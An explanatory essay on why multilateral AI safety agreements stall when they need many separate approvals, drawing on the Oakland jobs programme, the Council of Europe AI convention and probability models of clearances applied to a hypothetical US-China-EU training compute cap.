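# Why multilateral AI safety agreements fail when they need many separate approvals

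## What a clearance is and how an international agreement is made

A multilateral AI safety agreement is an arrangement in which three or more governments, sometimes together with AI companies, accept common limits or duties to reduce serious harm from AI. Most proposals concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Before an agreement changes anything, negotiators must settle a text, governments must sign it, legislatures must usually approve it, and regulators and companies must act on it. Any of them may refuse or take years. Researchers in public administration have studied this difficulty since the 1970s, mostly within single countries, and some of their basic terms come from research on a federal jobs programme in Oakland, California.

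### The Oakland jobs programme

In 1965 the US Congress set up the Economic Development Administration (EDA), an agency of the Department of Commerce, to pay for public works in places with high unemployment. The EDA focused on Oakland, where in 1966 it had $23 million to spend and promised 3,000 jobs. The main project was an aircraft maintenance hangar. The Port of Oakland, a local public body, would build it with federal money and lease it to World Airways. In return, the airline would hire long-term unemployed residents, most of them from racial minorities.

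*The EDA in Oakland*, a retrospective essay by O'Toole (2011), recounts that Congress had appropriated the money, local actors seemed supportive and there was little visible conflict. Yet after several years, almost nothing had been done. The contracts for the hangar's architectural plans went out only in mid-1971. By then the project had cost about $10 million and had produced perhaps 100 jobs, few of which went to the long-term unemployed.

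*Implementation* (Pressman and Wildavsky, 1973) shows that bargaining took up much of those years. The EDA wanted a right to reclaim its money if World Airways failed to hire as promised, but World would agree only to a written hiring plan. In 1968 the Port estimated that the hangar would run nearly $5 million over budget and asked the EDA to cover the difference. The EDA used the request to press World for firmer hiring commitments, then turned the Port down in early 1969. World replaced its hiring plan with a weaker one. The training scheme never started. It needed approval from World, the EDA, units of two other federal departments and California's employment department, and the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare vetoed it after nearly two years of reviews.

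That veto did a lot of damage because few of the unemployed had the skills for the planned jobs, as Miernyk (1977) points out in *EDA and the Objectives of Regional Development Policy*. He also says that a special task force within the EDA was trying to hurry the Oakland projects along, but the agency's Washington staff apparently did not feel the same pressure.

Pressman and Wildavsky counted 30 decision points, where the programme could continue only if somebody agreed, and 70 separate clearances across them. They calculated that even if each approval was almost certain, the programme was unlikely to get all 70. They attributed the failure to causes "of a prosaic and everyday character" (quoted in O'Toole): participants had to keep to agreements after reaching them, and the programme needed a great many approvals.

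The count does not prove that clearances made the programme fail. O'Toole observes that the two authors fitted their explanation to events afterwards. Miernyk thought Oakland a very difficult target from the start, so the programme might have disappointed even with every approval. Oakland's mayor, John Reading, denied that it had failed. He wrote to the *New York Times* that the Port had reported more than 5,000 jobs, about 40% of them for minorities, from a new terminal and industrial park. Miernyk could not settle the dispute, because the official labour statistics covered five counties and had no separate figures for Oakland. But Reading's figure concerned other projects, so even if it was right, the hangar was still years late and the training scheme was lost.

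### Clearances and veto players

A clearance is the agreement one actor must give before one step can go ahead. The Oakland training scheme was a single step, but it needed at least five clearances because at least five bodies had to approve it. World Airways had to give two clearances, one for the hiring terms and then another for the training scheme.

A veto player is an actor whose consent is necessary to change the existing policy. The term comes from comparative politics, where *Decision Making in Political Systems* (Tsebelis 1995) used it to compare countries by their capacity to change policy. A veto player can be one person, such as a president, or a body that decides by majority, such as a chamber of parliament. An ordinary US law needs the approval of the House, the Senate and the president, although two-thirds majorities in both chambers can override the president's refusal. Some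 actors gain a veto through politics rather than a constitution. Gehlbach's textbook chapter *Veto Players* gives the example of parties that join a governing coalition, which typically acquire a veto over policy change. The equivalent in an international agreement is an indispensable state, one without which the agreement could not achieve its purpose, whether or not the text requires that state to join.

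An actor that must approve several steps is one veto player but gives several clearances, so the two totals can differ widely. Suppose three states are making a treaty, and each government must agree to adopt the text, sign it and ratify it. That makes nine clearances. If each state's parliament must also approve ratification, the treaty needs 12 clearances from six veto players.

Simplifying an agreement can remove clearances without removing veto players. If the three states decided that signature alone would bind them, with parliaments approving beforehand, they would save three clearances but still have to satisfy the same six veto players. Tsebelis (2003) argues in *Veto Players* that policy becomes harder to change as veto players grow in number or their preferences move further apart, since either can shrink the win-set, the set of outcomes that all of them prefer to the existing policy.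 A count of clearances doesn't measure preferences, but it does show how often an actor gets the chance to delay, reconsider or ask for something in return, as the EDA did when the Port returned to request more money.

### From mandate to amendment

International agreements on AI take three main forms. A treaty creates legal duties for the states that consent to it. A political declaration, such as the Bletchley Declaration that 28 countries and the European Union endorsed in November 2023, records what governments intend without binding them in law. A company pledge is a public promise by AI developers, such as the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that 16 companies made around the Seoul summit in May 2024. Declarations and pledges need fewer clearances because they do not require ratification, which also makes them easier for a later government or new company management to drop.

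A treaty takes the longest route to agreement, and the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence illustrates most of the stages. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 European states, separate from the European Union. Council of Europe (2026) describes the convention as the first legally binding international treaty to make the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention does not limit frontier AI development, and a treaty that did would probably face harder bargaining at every stage.

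Governments first agree on a mandate to negotiate, which settles who will take part and what the talks may cover. A state that dislikes a subject can try to exclude it at this stage, before any text is drafted. The participants then negotiate the text. According to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*, the talks on the convention involved the Council's 46 members, the European Union and 11 other countries, including the United States, Canada, Israel and Japan. Companies, academics and civil society groups attended as observers, so they could try to persuade the negotiators but had no clearance of their own.

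Adoption fixes an agreement's wording but does not by itself bind anyone. The Council's Committee of Ministers adopted the convention on 17 May 2024. The number of clearances adoption requires depends on the procedure. Under a consensus rule, one participating state can block a text by objecting, but under a voting rule it may be outvoted.

Each government then decides whether to sign. The convention opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, and Eunews (2024) listed ten first signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. Canada and Japan signed in February 2025 and Armenia in January 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database entry *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. Albania became the 21st signatory on 15 June 2026. Signing a treaty of this kind signals an intention to go further. Under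 the general law of treaties, a signatory should not act to defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime, but it is not yet bound by the duties in the text.

Those duties require ratification, a state's formal consent to be bound, which usually follows domestic approval. The EU's approval included a European Parliament vote of 455 in favour and 101 against, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). According to the Council of Europe, the EU ratified on 15 May 2026, 20 months after signing. In mid-2026, a Council of Europe leaflet still listed this as the only ratification.

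A treaty enters into force when it begins to bind the states that have ratified it, and most treaties set a threshold for this. This convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. It then takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month waiting period, so a fifth ratification on 10 March would bring it into force on 1 July. Because the EU is not a member of the Council, its ratification counts towards the five but not towards the three. On the mid-2026 figures, the convention needed four more ratifications, at least three of them from member states. The leaflet calls implementation "the next step", but the convention did not yet bind anyone.

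After a treaty enters into force, it has to take effect in domestic law. In some countries a ratified treaty has legal force directly, while in others the legislature must pass a separate statute. Legislatures often pass that statute before ratification, so the order of the stages is not fixed. Regulators may then have to write detailed rules and find staff to enforce them. Compliance is the long stage after that, in which ministries and companies keep doing what the rules require.

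The Oakland case covers only these last stages. Pressman and Wildavsky left out how Congress created and funded the policy, so their count starts roughly where a treaty has already entered into force and become domestic law. A treaty needs one series of clearances to reach that point and a second series, like the one in Oakland, to have any effect.

The final stage is amendment. An ordinary amendment needs its own negotiation, adoption and ratification, and it commonly binds only the states that accept it. An AI treaty might apply to every system trained with more than a set amount of computation, called a compute threshold, and developers could make that threshold obsolete faster than parliaments could approve a new one.

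### Five kinds of failure

Pressman and Wildavsky did not want "lack of implementation" to describe programmes that had never started. *The Policy Implementation Process* (1975) builds on this point by dating implementation from when a decision exists and the funds are committed. Treaties need finer distinctions because they can fail at more points and the remedies differ.

The most obvious way for an agreement to fail is that negotiators never produce a text. In 1995, the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva agreed on a mandate to negotiate a ban on producing fissile material for weapons, but after decades of meetings its members have not produced a treaty.

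Negotiators may instead dilute the text until it asks for so little that everybody can accept it. Article 3 of the AI convention leaves room for this. It obliges each party to address the risks from private companies' AI, but lets the party choose between applying the convention's principles to companies and taking other appropriate measures. Ukraine chose other measures when it signed, according to the Dutch Treaty Database, and the EU filed a declaration on private actors when it ratified. Whether this dilutes the convention depends on what the parties do, because a state with strict domestic rules loses nothing by relying on them, but one without such rules could promise very little. The dilution was clearer in Oakland, where the EDA got World Airways to sign by giving up the right to reclaim its money.

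A treaty can also have a strong text and never take effect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, adopted in 1996, is still not in force because some of the states that it lists by name have not ratified it. It is too early to put the AI convention in this group, since two years is not long for a treaty to collect ratifications.

Treaties can also take effect without the states they most need. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases entered into force in 2005 without the United States, then the largest emitter. The AI convention could enter into force without binding the United States or China, because ratifications by Albania, Andorra, Iceland and Liechtenstein, added to the EU's, would meet its threshold. That may be acceptable for a convention on human rights, but an agreement to limit frontier AI without those two countries would miss most of the companies it was meant to cover.

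Finally, states may fail to carry out an agreement after it enters into force. The Soviet Union was a party to the Biological Weapons Convention from its entry into force in 1975, but went on to run a very large secret biological weapons programme. Implementation can also fail without bad faith, as in Oakland, where the hangar went unbuilt for years even though the law and the money were in place.

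Counting clearances is most useful against two of these failures, the missing text and the treaty that never takes effect, because both happen when someone withholds a required approval. It is a poor guide to dilution, where the parties give every approval but the problem is what they approved. The remedies can also work against each other. A lower entry-into-force threshold makes a treaty more likely to take effect, but also more likely to do so without the states that matter most.

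## Listing the approvals an AI safety agreement needs

To list the clearances an agreement needs, start from its duties rather than from a list of important institutions. Working from institutions, it is easy to include everyone with an opinion and forget the people who have to do the work later. The procedure has four steps:

1. Write down each duty in the text as something a party must do, such as "admit inspectors to large data centres".
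2. Name everyone who must act before the duty can take effect, from the minister who signs to the company that unlocks the building.
3. For each of them, ask whether a refusal would stop the duty, and whether it would do so everywhere or only in one place.
4. Record who can override the refusal, and what they would need in order to do it.

The answers show how to mark each entry. An actor has a formal veto if the law gives it the power to block the step. It has a practical veto if it lacks that power but nobody can force it to cooperate or replace it. If others can overrule or work around it, it is a source of delay. Delay is worth recording because it can do as much harm as a refusal, as it did in Oakland.

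### A three-party example

Suppose the United States, China and the European Union agree to cap the compute used in AI training runs and to admit each other's inspectors. No such treaty exists, but Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted the full text of a similar one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of AI much smarter than people.

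Their draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a computer performs. It bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. They estimate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week and 10^24 in two years. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train its V3 model, so the cap would ban new training runs as large as some already completed by 2025.

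In the draft, the United States and China run an executive council in which each has a veto. The example used here gives the EU a third seat with the same rights. Each party then has four duties:

- prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP;
- make developers report runs above 10^22 FLOP and wait for written approval from all three parties' inspectors;
- register large clusters of AI chips and open the data centres that house them to inspectors;
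- pay a share of what the inspections cost.

In the United States, the duty to open data centres to foreign inspectors would need several approvals. The president and the Senate would first have to bind the country to the treaty. That would probably not be enough to give inspectors the right to enter a private building, so Congress would also have to pass a law, much as it did in 1998 to make US companies comply with the Chemical Weapons Convention. An agency would then write the detailed rules, and each data centre's owner would have to let the inspectors in. Congress would have a formal veto, because its refusal to pass the law would block inspections throughout the country and nobody could overrule it. An owner's refusal would block inspection at only one site, and would merely delay it if the law let a court issue a warrant.

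The method of inspection also affects whose approval is needed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) compares visits to data centres with chips that report their own location. Governments could start visits immediately, but they would need physical access. These chips would make many visits unnecessary, but chipmakers would have to build them and protect them against tampering. Scher and Thiergart also point out that concentrating AI chips in fewer countries reduces the number of governments that must take part.

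### How the United States binds itself

In US law, a treaty is an agreement that the president signs and then ratifies with the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. If all 100 senators vote, 34 can block it. Even after the Senate consents, the president can decline to ratify the treaty.

The Senate can also attach conditions. *International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan 2023), a Congressional Research Service guide, explains that the president cannot ratify a treaty without accepting them. If a condition changes US obligations under the treaty, the other parties must accept it too, so a Senate vote can create a need for further approvals from parties such as China and the European Union.

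Mulligan cites an estimate that more than 90% of US international agreements are executive agreements, which the president concludes without the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty needs. What such an agreement can do depends on the source of the president's authority.

A sole executive agreement rests on the president's own constitutional powers. Presidents have used these agreements to settle financial claims with foreign governments and, in 1973, to end US participation in the Vietnam War. They are legally safest on matters the president alone decides, such as whether to recognise a foreign government. Where authority is unclear, courts may consider whether Congress approved, stayed silent or objected.

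A cap on private companies' training runs is very different from recognising a government. The president could perhaps promise to use powers that Congress has already granted, such as control over chip exports, but a general ban on large training runs would probably need a new law. Some scholars think a president needs no specific authorisation if existing law is enough to carry out the agreement and Congress has not opposed it. The Obama administration also used this argument for the Paris Agreement on climate change. Critics reply that every agreement needs a basis in the Constitution, a ratified treaty or an act of Congress.

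The president can also make executive agreements under an earlier treaty that authorises them. This would not establish the training cap, but it could help the parties settle technical details later.

The most realistic alternative is a congressional-executive agreement, which both chambers authorise through ordinary legislation, as they did for the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA). It needs a majority in each chamber instead of a two-thirds vote in the Senate, although the Senate usually needs 60 votes to end debate on a bill. The House gains no new veto, because the training cap would need a domestic law anyway. One statute could both approve the agreement and give it effect, so the United States would need five clearances instead of seven: the president's signature on the agreement, votes in the House and the Senate, the president's signature on the law, and the president's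 final consent to be bound.

It is less clear whether the Senate would accept this. Courts have never settled which agreements must be treaties, and a federal appeals court declined to decide whether NAFTA had to be one because it considered the question political. Arms control agreements have usually been treaties, but the 1972 SALT I Interim Agreement, which set the first US–Soviet limits on strategic missile launchers, was a congressional-executive agreement. A federal statute on GovInfo bars commitments that limit US forces or armaments "in a militarily significant manner" unless they are made by treaty or Congress passes a further law. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Validity of Congressional-Executive Agreements that Substantially Modify the United States' Obligations* (1996) concludes that Congress can authorise the president to change even an existing arms control treaty without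 the Senate's two-thirds consent.

When the Senate approved several arms control treaties, it declared that it would consider militarily significant limits only as treaties. It is unclear whether a training cap is such a limit, though the case would be stronger if the cap covered the armed forces' own AI. The State Department weighs eight factors when it chooses an agreement's form, including past practice, Congress's preference and whether the agreement needs new legislation. A careful list of approvals should therefore assume that the agreement will be a treaty and note the alternative beside the Senate's entry.

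The president can also make a non-binding commitment without Congress, but it would not create any new legal power over developers or data centres.

### How China binds itself

The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *中华人民共和国缔结条约程序法* (1990), the law on concluding treaties, sets out China's formal steps. The ministry, or another department working with it, prepares a draft and submits it to the State Council, China's cabinet. Negotiators must return to the State Council for approval of any major change. After signature, the State Council examines the treaty again and refers it to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which acts for the legislature between its annual sessions. The president then ratifies the treaty in accordance with the Standing Committee's decision. This last step does not count as a clearance because the law gives the president no separate choice.

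Some agreements need only the State Council's approval, but the training cap would probably need the Standing Committee's too. The Standing Committee must decide on political treaties, agreements that conflict with existing Chinese law, and any agreement that its parties have made subject to ratification. Negotiators can therefore send an agreement to the Standing Committee, whatever its subject, by including a clause that requires ratification.

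The Communist Party's leadership is involved earlier. Xinhua's *China rolls out regulations on concluding treaties* (2022) describes rules, in force since January 2023, under which officials must report treaties involving vital national interests to the Party's Central Committee before concluding them. Security is one of the fields the rules name. The Foreign Relations Law, translated by China Briefing (2023), makes the "central leading agency for foreign affairs", a Party commission, responsible for decisions on foreign policy. The decisive approval probably comes from that commission, even though the 1990 law has no such step.

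The same rules bar local governments from making treaties unless the Constitution, the law or the State Council authorises them to. A province with many data centres therefore has no formal veto, although its officials could still be slow to help inspectors.

### How the European Union binds itself

The European Commission, the EU's executive, usually negotiates agreements and proposes that the EU join them. Ministers from the 27 member states then decide in the Council of the EU (not the Council of Europe). The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) explains that the European Parliament must consent before the Council decides on the AI convention, because Parliament normally shares the power to legislate on the subject. The Council decides by qualified majority, which usually means at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population,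 so no single government can block the decision.

The EU took 20 months to ratify the AI convention even though none of the institutions involved refused it. The longest wait was for the Commission, which took almost nine months to propose final approval, in June 2025. In July, the Council of the European Union's *Written procedure to approve the decision to request the consent* (2025) began the request for Parliament's consent. Parliament gave it in March 2026, and the Council took its final decision in April. The training cap would face the same steps with much more at stake.

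All this assumes that the EU can join alone, in what officials call an "EU-only" agreement. It can do so if the subject falls within its exclusive powers, for instance because the agreement might affect common EU rules. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026) applied this test to the AI convention. The EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, already covered most of the same subjects, so the Council concluded that only the EU should become a party.

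The training cap might not pass that test. The AI convention excludes national security, which the EU's treaties leave to each member state, and it excludes most research and development on systems not yet available for use. But a training cap applies to models still in development, and the other parties would hardly trust it if it exempted military and intelligence agencies. The Council decided that officials should assess each future AI agreement separately, which left the question open.

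If the cap went beyond the EU's powers, it would become a "mixed" agreement, which the EU and its member states join together, and every member state would also have to ratify it. That would add more than 27 approvals, because many member states have two parliamentary chambers and Belgium may also need the consent of its regional parliaments. Negotiators could try to avoid this by limiting the cap to civilian AI, but the United States and China would then have to accept a gap in European coverage or ask the member states to close it through a separate agreement.

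A dispute over votes could turn one European ratification of the AI convention into as many as 28. The EU wants 27 votes in the body that will oversee the convention, one for each member state. If it doesn't get them, the Council wants the Commission to propose allowing the member states to join alongside the EU.

### Approvals after ratification

After ratification, China and the United States would need domestic rules for the cap, and the EU would need new legislation because the AI Act does not ban training runs above a set size. Several other actors would then have to do their part:

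- Export-control agencies must license shipments of AI chips and chipmaking equipment in line with the agreement.
- AI regulators must write the rules for counting and reporting the computation used in training.
- Data-centre owners must register their chips and let inspectors in.
- Chipmakers must let monitors follow new chips from the factory to a registered data centre.
- Developers must show inspectors their training code and data, then wait for approval before starting a monitored run.

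Governments can overrule most of these actors, at least in law. A US data-centre owner could demand compensation if the government took its property, but Scher and colleagues propose leaving large data centres in private hands and only monitoring them. A developer that withheld its code would mainly hurt itself, because it could not legally start its training run.

Chipmakers are harder to overrule because most of the world's AI chips come from Taiwan, which would not be a party. Scher and colleagues suggest copying an arrangement for nuclear power. Taiwan is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty but lets international inspectors into its nuclear facilities under a three-way agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Without something similar, the three parties could inspect known data centres but would struggle to track new chips. Taiwan therefore has a practical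 veto over part of the agreement, even if the text never mentions it, and a list of only the signatories would omit that veto.

### Common counting errors

Counting everyone a government consults makes the list too long. In February 2026, two committees produced the European Parliament's *Recommendation on the draft Council decision* (2026) on the AI convention, but the decision belonged to the full Parliament. The US State Department consults congressional leaders about whether an agreement should be a treaty, but it does not need their permission. In China, government departments must consult the Ministry of Justice if they find that a treaty conflicts with domestic law. None of this advice can block an agreement. However, an adviser that controls the timetable belongs on the list as a source of delay. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee, for example, can hold up a treaty for years by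 not sending it to the full Senate.

It is also a mistake to count two actors as independent when the same leadership decides for both. Rules published by the National People's Congress (2022) require its Standing Committee to uphold the leadership of the Communist Party. If the Party's leaders have already approved a treaty, the committee's vote adds some delay but very little risk of rejection. Both approvals should stay on the list, with a note that they in effect come from one veto player. A US export-control agency and the president it answers to are a similar case. A European government and its parliament should be counted as independent, because a minister who votes for an agreement in Brussels may not have a majority at home.

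A list that leaves out recurring approvals is too short. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the council adopts the budget by consensus. With three members and an annual budget, the members must give 30 approvals in ten years, not counting legislatures' votes to provide the money. The council must also appoint the head of the inspection body every four years. The head can change the compute threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it.

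Approvals of individual training runs would soon outnumber all of these. If developers proposed 100 monitored runs a year, the inspectors would have to give 300 approvals. One refusal would stop only one run, but a party that refused every run could effectively ban mid-sized training without amending the treaty.

Renewing an agreement can require repeating the whole approval process, as amending it does. SALT I's interim limits were meant to last only five years. A training cap with a similar end date would need its approvals again to be extended. China's 1990 law also applies the procedure for concluding a treaty to amendments and withdrawal.

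### The example's clearances

In the table, the United States uses the treaty route and the EU joins alone. Agreeing on the text and signing it count as one step. In this case, the parties need 22 clearances to ratify the treaty and pass domestic laws: seven in the United States, five in China and ten in the EU. Nine actors give these clearances, or seven if China's three count as one. If the agreement were mixed, the total would rise to at least 49. These totals exclude the remaining rows because the number of clearances there depends on how many sites, training runs and years the agreement covers.

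| Who must agree | To what | Clearances | Mark | Who can override or get round a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US president | Signing, sending the treaty to the Senate, ratifying | 3 | Formal veto | Nobody |
| US Senate | The treaty, by two-thirds of senators present | 1 | Formal veto | Both chambers could approve an executive agreement instead |
| US House, Senate and president | Domestic law | 3 | Formal veto | Two-thirds of both chambers can override the president |
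| Senate Foreign Relations Committee | Sending the treaty to the full Senate | Not counted | Source of delay | The full Senate |
| Chinese Communist Party leadership | Concluding the treaty | 1 | Practical veto | Nobody |
| China's State Council | The draft, then the signed text | 2 | Formal veto | Party leadership |
| Standing Committee of the National People's Congress | Ratification and domestic law | 2 | Formal veto, but same will as the Party leadership | Party leadership |
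| European Commission | Proposals to negotiate, sign, conclude and legislate | 4 | Formal veto | Nobody, though the Council can request a proposal |
| Council of the EU | Negotiating, signing, concluding and legislating | 4 | Formal veto | Nobody, though a majority can outvote single governments |
| European Parliament | The treaty and EU legislation | 2 | Formal veto | Nobody |
| EU member states, if the agreement is mixed | Ratification | At least 27 | Formal veto | The EU may be able to apply its own part provisionally |
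| Export-control agencies | Licences for chips and equipment | Recurring | Source of delay | Their governments |
| AI regulators | Rules for counting and reporting computation | At least one set per party | Source of delay | Governments and legislatures |
| Data-centre owners | Registration and access | One or more per site | Source of delay | Courts, if the law allows warrants |
| Taiwan and its chipmakers | Tracking of new chips | Continuing | Practical veto | Nobody among the three parties acting together |
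| Developers | Showing code and data to inspectors | One per monitored run | Source of delay | Regulators can block the run |
| The three council members | Budgets, appointments and lasting threshold changes | 3 per decision | Formal veto | Nobody |
| The three parties' inspectors | Each monitored training run | 3 per run | Formal veto over that run | The government that sent the inspector |
| Legislatures | Money for inspections | Usually every year | Formal veto | Nobody |

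## Calculating the chance that every approval is given

The three-party training cap needs 22 clearances before it becomes law in the United States, China and the EU. The simplest way to estimate its chances is to assign each clearance a probability and multiply them together, as Pressman and Wildavsky did for Oakland. Later researchers found serious faults in this method, but most of the better methods build on it.

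### Multiplying the probabilities

Suppose an agreement needs two approvals, and each actor will agree with probability 0.9. If the decisions are independent, meaning that knowing one tells you nothing about the other, both actors agree with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. A third approval lowers this to 0.729. For n approvals, each with probability p:

chance that everyone agrees = p^n

At p = 0.95, the chance of getting all 22 clearances for the training cap is 0.32. Pressman and Wildavsky used the same formula for Oakland's 70 clearances, and the table compares their printed figures with the correct results.

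| Chance of each approval | Chance of all 70 | Figure printed in *Implementation* | Number of clearances that brings the chance below half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.495 | 0.489 | 69 |
| 0.95 | 0.028 | 0.00395 | 14 |
| 0.90 | 0.00063 (about 1 in 1,600) | 0.000644 | 7 |
| 0.80 | 0.00000016 (about 1 in 6 million) | 0.000000125 | 4 |

Three of the printed figures are close enough for practical purposes, but the one for 0.95 is too low by a factor of seven. At the corrected odds of 1 in 36, the programme is still unlikely to succeed, but the error matters because many readers would consider 0.95 realistic.

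Real actors are not all equally likely to agree, so the calculation should multiply their individual probabilities rather than use the average. If 21 approvals each have a 0.99 chance and one has a 0.3 chance, the chance of getting all 22 is 0.24. Using the average of 0.959 for all 22 would give 0.39, which is too optimistic. One doubtful actor, such as a US Senate that needs a two-thirds majority, can lower the overall chance more than all the routine approvals combined.

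### Bowen's four corrections

Many federal programmes work, even though the formula implies that large public programmes should almost never succeed. Pressman and Wildavsky put this puzzle in their subtitle, part of which reads *Why It's Amazing that Federal Programs Work at All*. The calculation must therefore leave something out.

In *The Pressman-Wildavsky Paradox*, Bowen (1982) used two rules of probability besides multiplication: the additive rule, which gives the chance that one of several alternatives happens, and conditional probability, the chance of one event given that another has happened. These rules let her account for four tactics: persistence, packaging clearances, starting bandwagons and reducing the policy. Including them made her much more optimistic about implementation. The row for 70 clearances at 0.8, with odds of 1 in 6 million, is a good test of how much each tactic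 can improve the odds.

Persistence means asking again after a refusal. If an actor agrees with probability 0.8 each time, the chance that it first agrees at the first request is 0.8, at the second 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and at the third 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032, which add up to 0.992. In general, the chance of at least one approval in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With up to three tries at each of 70 clearances, a programme succeeds with probability 0.992^70, or 0.57, whereas with one try at each it is almost certain to fail. Two tries would give only 0.06, and four would give 0.89.

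Asking again helps only if an actor that refused might later approve. Some actors refuse because the timing is bad or the request was badly prepared, but others object to the whole idea and will refuse every time. If each of 70 actors has a 2% chance of always refusing, the chance that all of them approve can't exceed 0.98^70, or about 0.24, however many times negotiators ask. Negotiators therefore need to know why an actor refused before they count on a second try.

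Packaging combines several clearances into one decision. If the 70 clearances become ten packages of seven, and each package passes with probability 0.8, the programme succeeds with probability 0.107. A package is usually harder to pass than a single item, because an actor who dislikes one part may reject all of it. But seven separate approvals with a 0.8 chance each have a 0.21 chance of all being given, so packaging helps whenever the package's chance of passing is above 0.21. The congressional-executive agreement is one such package. Cutting the US clearances from seven to five would raise the chance of US approval from 0.48 to 0.59 if each has a 0.9 chance of passing.

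A bandwagon forms when one approval makes the next more likely. The formula then becomes:

chance that everyone agrees = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Here p₁ is the first actor's chance of agreeing, and each later figure is that actor's chance of agreeing given that everyone before it has agreed. *Approximations to Large Probabilities of All Successes for General Case* (Walsh and Kelleher, 1969) used such conditional probabilities to study efforts that succeed only if every step does. Suppose the first actor has a 20% chance of refusing, and each approval cuts the next actor's risk of refusing by a tenth, to 18%, then 16.2%, and so on. The probability that all 70 agree is then 0.12. It is this high mostly because the later actors are almost certain to agree when their turn comes.

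Bandwagons give negotiators a reason to consider the order of their requests. It makes sense to start with an actor whose agreement would influence many others, but only if that actor is likely to agree. A prominent refusal can lead others to refuse and make it harder to try again.

Reducing the policy means dropping the parts that cause the most trouble. Suppose 60 of the 70 clearances each have a 0.99 chance of being given, and the other ten, all for one controversial part, each have a 0.8 chance. The whole programme then succeeds with probability 0.06, compared with 0.55 without the controversial part. If a failed programme is worth nothing, the smaller one is the better choice as long as it keeps at least 11% of the full programme's benefit. Some reductions would not keep even that much. A training cap without inspections would need fewer approvals, but it might be worth very little if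 the parties could not verify each other's compliance.

The tactics are more powerful in combination. Ten packages at 0.8, with three tries for each, succeed with probability 0.92.

### Where the probabilities come from

The estimate depends heavily on its assumptions, which can move it from 1 in 6 million to 92%. Alexander (1989), in *Improbable Implementation*, tested the sensitivity of Pressman and Wildavsky's original model and concluded that their apparent proof depended on their assumptions and computations. He also concluded that the probabilities had no empirical basis and that the model fitted only one special case of implementation.

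With 70 clearances, raising p by 1% of its value doubles the chance that every approval is given, because 1.01^70 is about 2. Raising p from 0.95 to 0.99 makes success 18 times as likely. These two values are very hard to tell apart in practice. An observer would have to see about 300 approvals in a row to be 95% confident that an actor approves at least 99% of the time. No legislature has voted on anything like 300 AI treaties, so any estimate of its chance of approving the next one is a judgement based on other kinds of decision.

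Alexander's objection about the special case also matters for treaties. The formula applies when each actor decides once, any refusal is final and there is no other way to reach the goal, but many agreements have alternative routes. If the training cap had a 0.3 chance as a US treaty and a 0.5 chance as a congressional-executive agreement, and the two were independent, at least one would succeed with probability 1 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65. The true figure would be lower because many of the same senators would vote on both, but it could not be below 0.5.

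Alexander thought researchers could develop better models and suggested that implementation may even require organisations to depend on one another. If so, assuming independence is the wrong place to start, as well as unrealistic.

In *The thesis of incongruent implementation*, Hupe (2011) named the underlying claim that the more links there are between a policy's intentions and its results, the less likely the results are to match the intentions. He found that policymakers still commonly believed this, but scholars had hardly investigated it since Bowen's critique, although researchers in several other fields had begun to study what happens between a government's intentions and its performance. Hupe's wording also allows for results that partly match intentions, whereas under the formula, a programme that loses one of its 70 approvals has failed completely.

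*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) still uses the multiplicative form, applying it to AI governance in a toy model where ethics reviewers can give advice but cannot stop anything. If n actors share responsibility equally and each coordinates with probability α, the fraction of responsibility that anyone can enforce is α^(n−1)/n. With five actors and α = 0.9, the fraction is 0.13. If somebody holds a binding veto, it is 1. The model has the same weakness that Alexander found in the older one, because α is not measured and the value of 1 is assumed rather than derived.

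Similar arithmetic can support a case for adding a veto, because requiring approval for something makes it less likely, which is useful when it is dangerous. The training cap would work this way once it was in force. If every training run needed approval from all three parties' inspectors, and each party's inspectors independently approved 90% of proposals, about 27% of runs would not go ahead. Whether that was a success would depend on which runs the inspectors stopped. Requiring the same three approvals for the inspectors' own budget would make inspections harder to fund.

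### Approvals that share a cause

Governments often agree or refuse for the same reasons. A serious AI accident might make all of them more willing to accept limits, while a military crisis might make all of them less willing. Shared causes like these make decisions move together even if the actors pay no attention to each other, unlike bandwagons, in which one actor responds to another.

Suppose an agreement needs 20 approvals, and there is an even chance that the political climate will be good or bad. In a good climate, each actor agrees with probability 0.98, and in a bad one with probability 0.5. Within each climate, the decisions are independent. The calculation has to cover the two climates separately:

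0.5 × 0.98^20 + 0.5 × 0.5^20 = 0.33

Nearly all of this chance comes from the good climate, where the agreement succeeds about two times in three. In the bad climate, it has roughly a one in a million chance. Someone who ignored the climate would take each actor's average approval rate of 74% and calculate 0.74^20, which is about 0.002. That is too low by a factor of more than 100, even though the average is correct.

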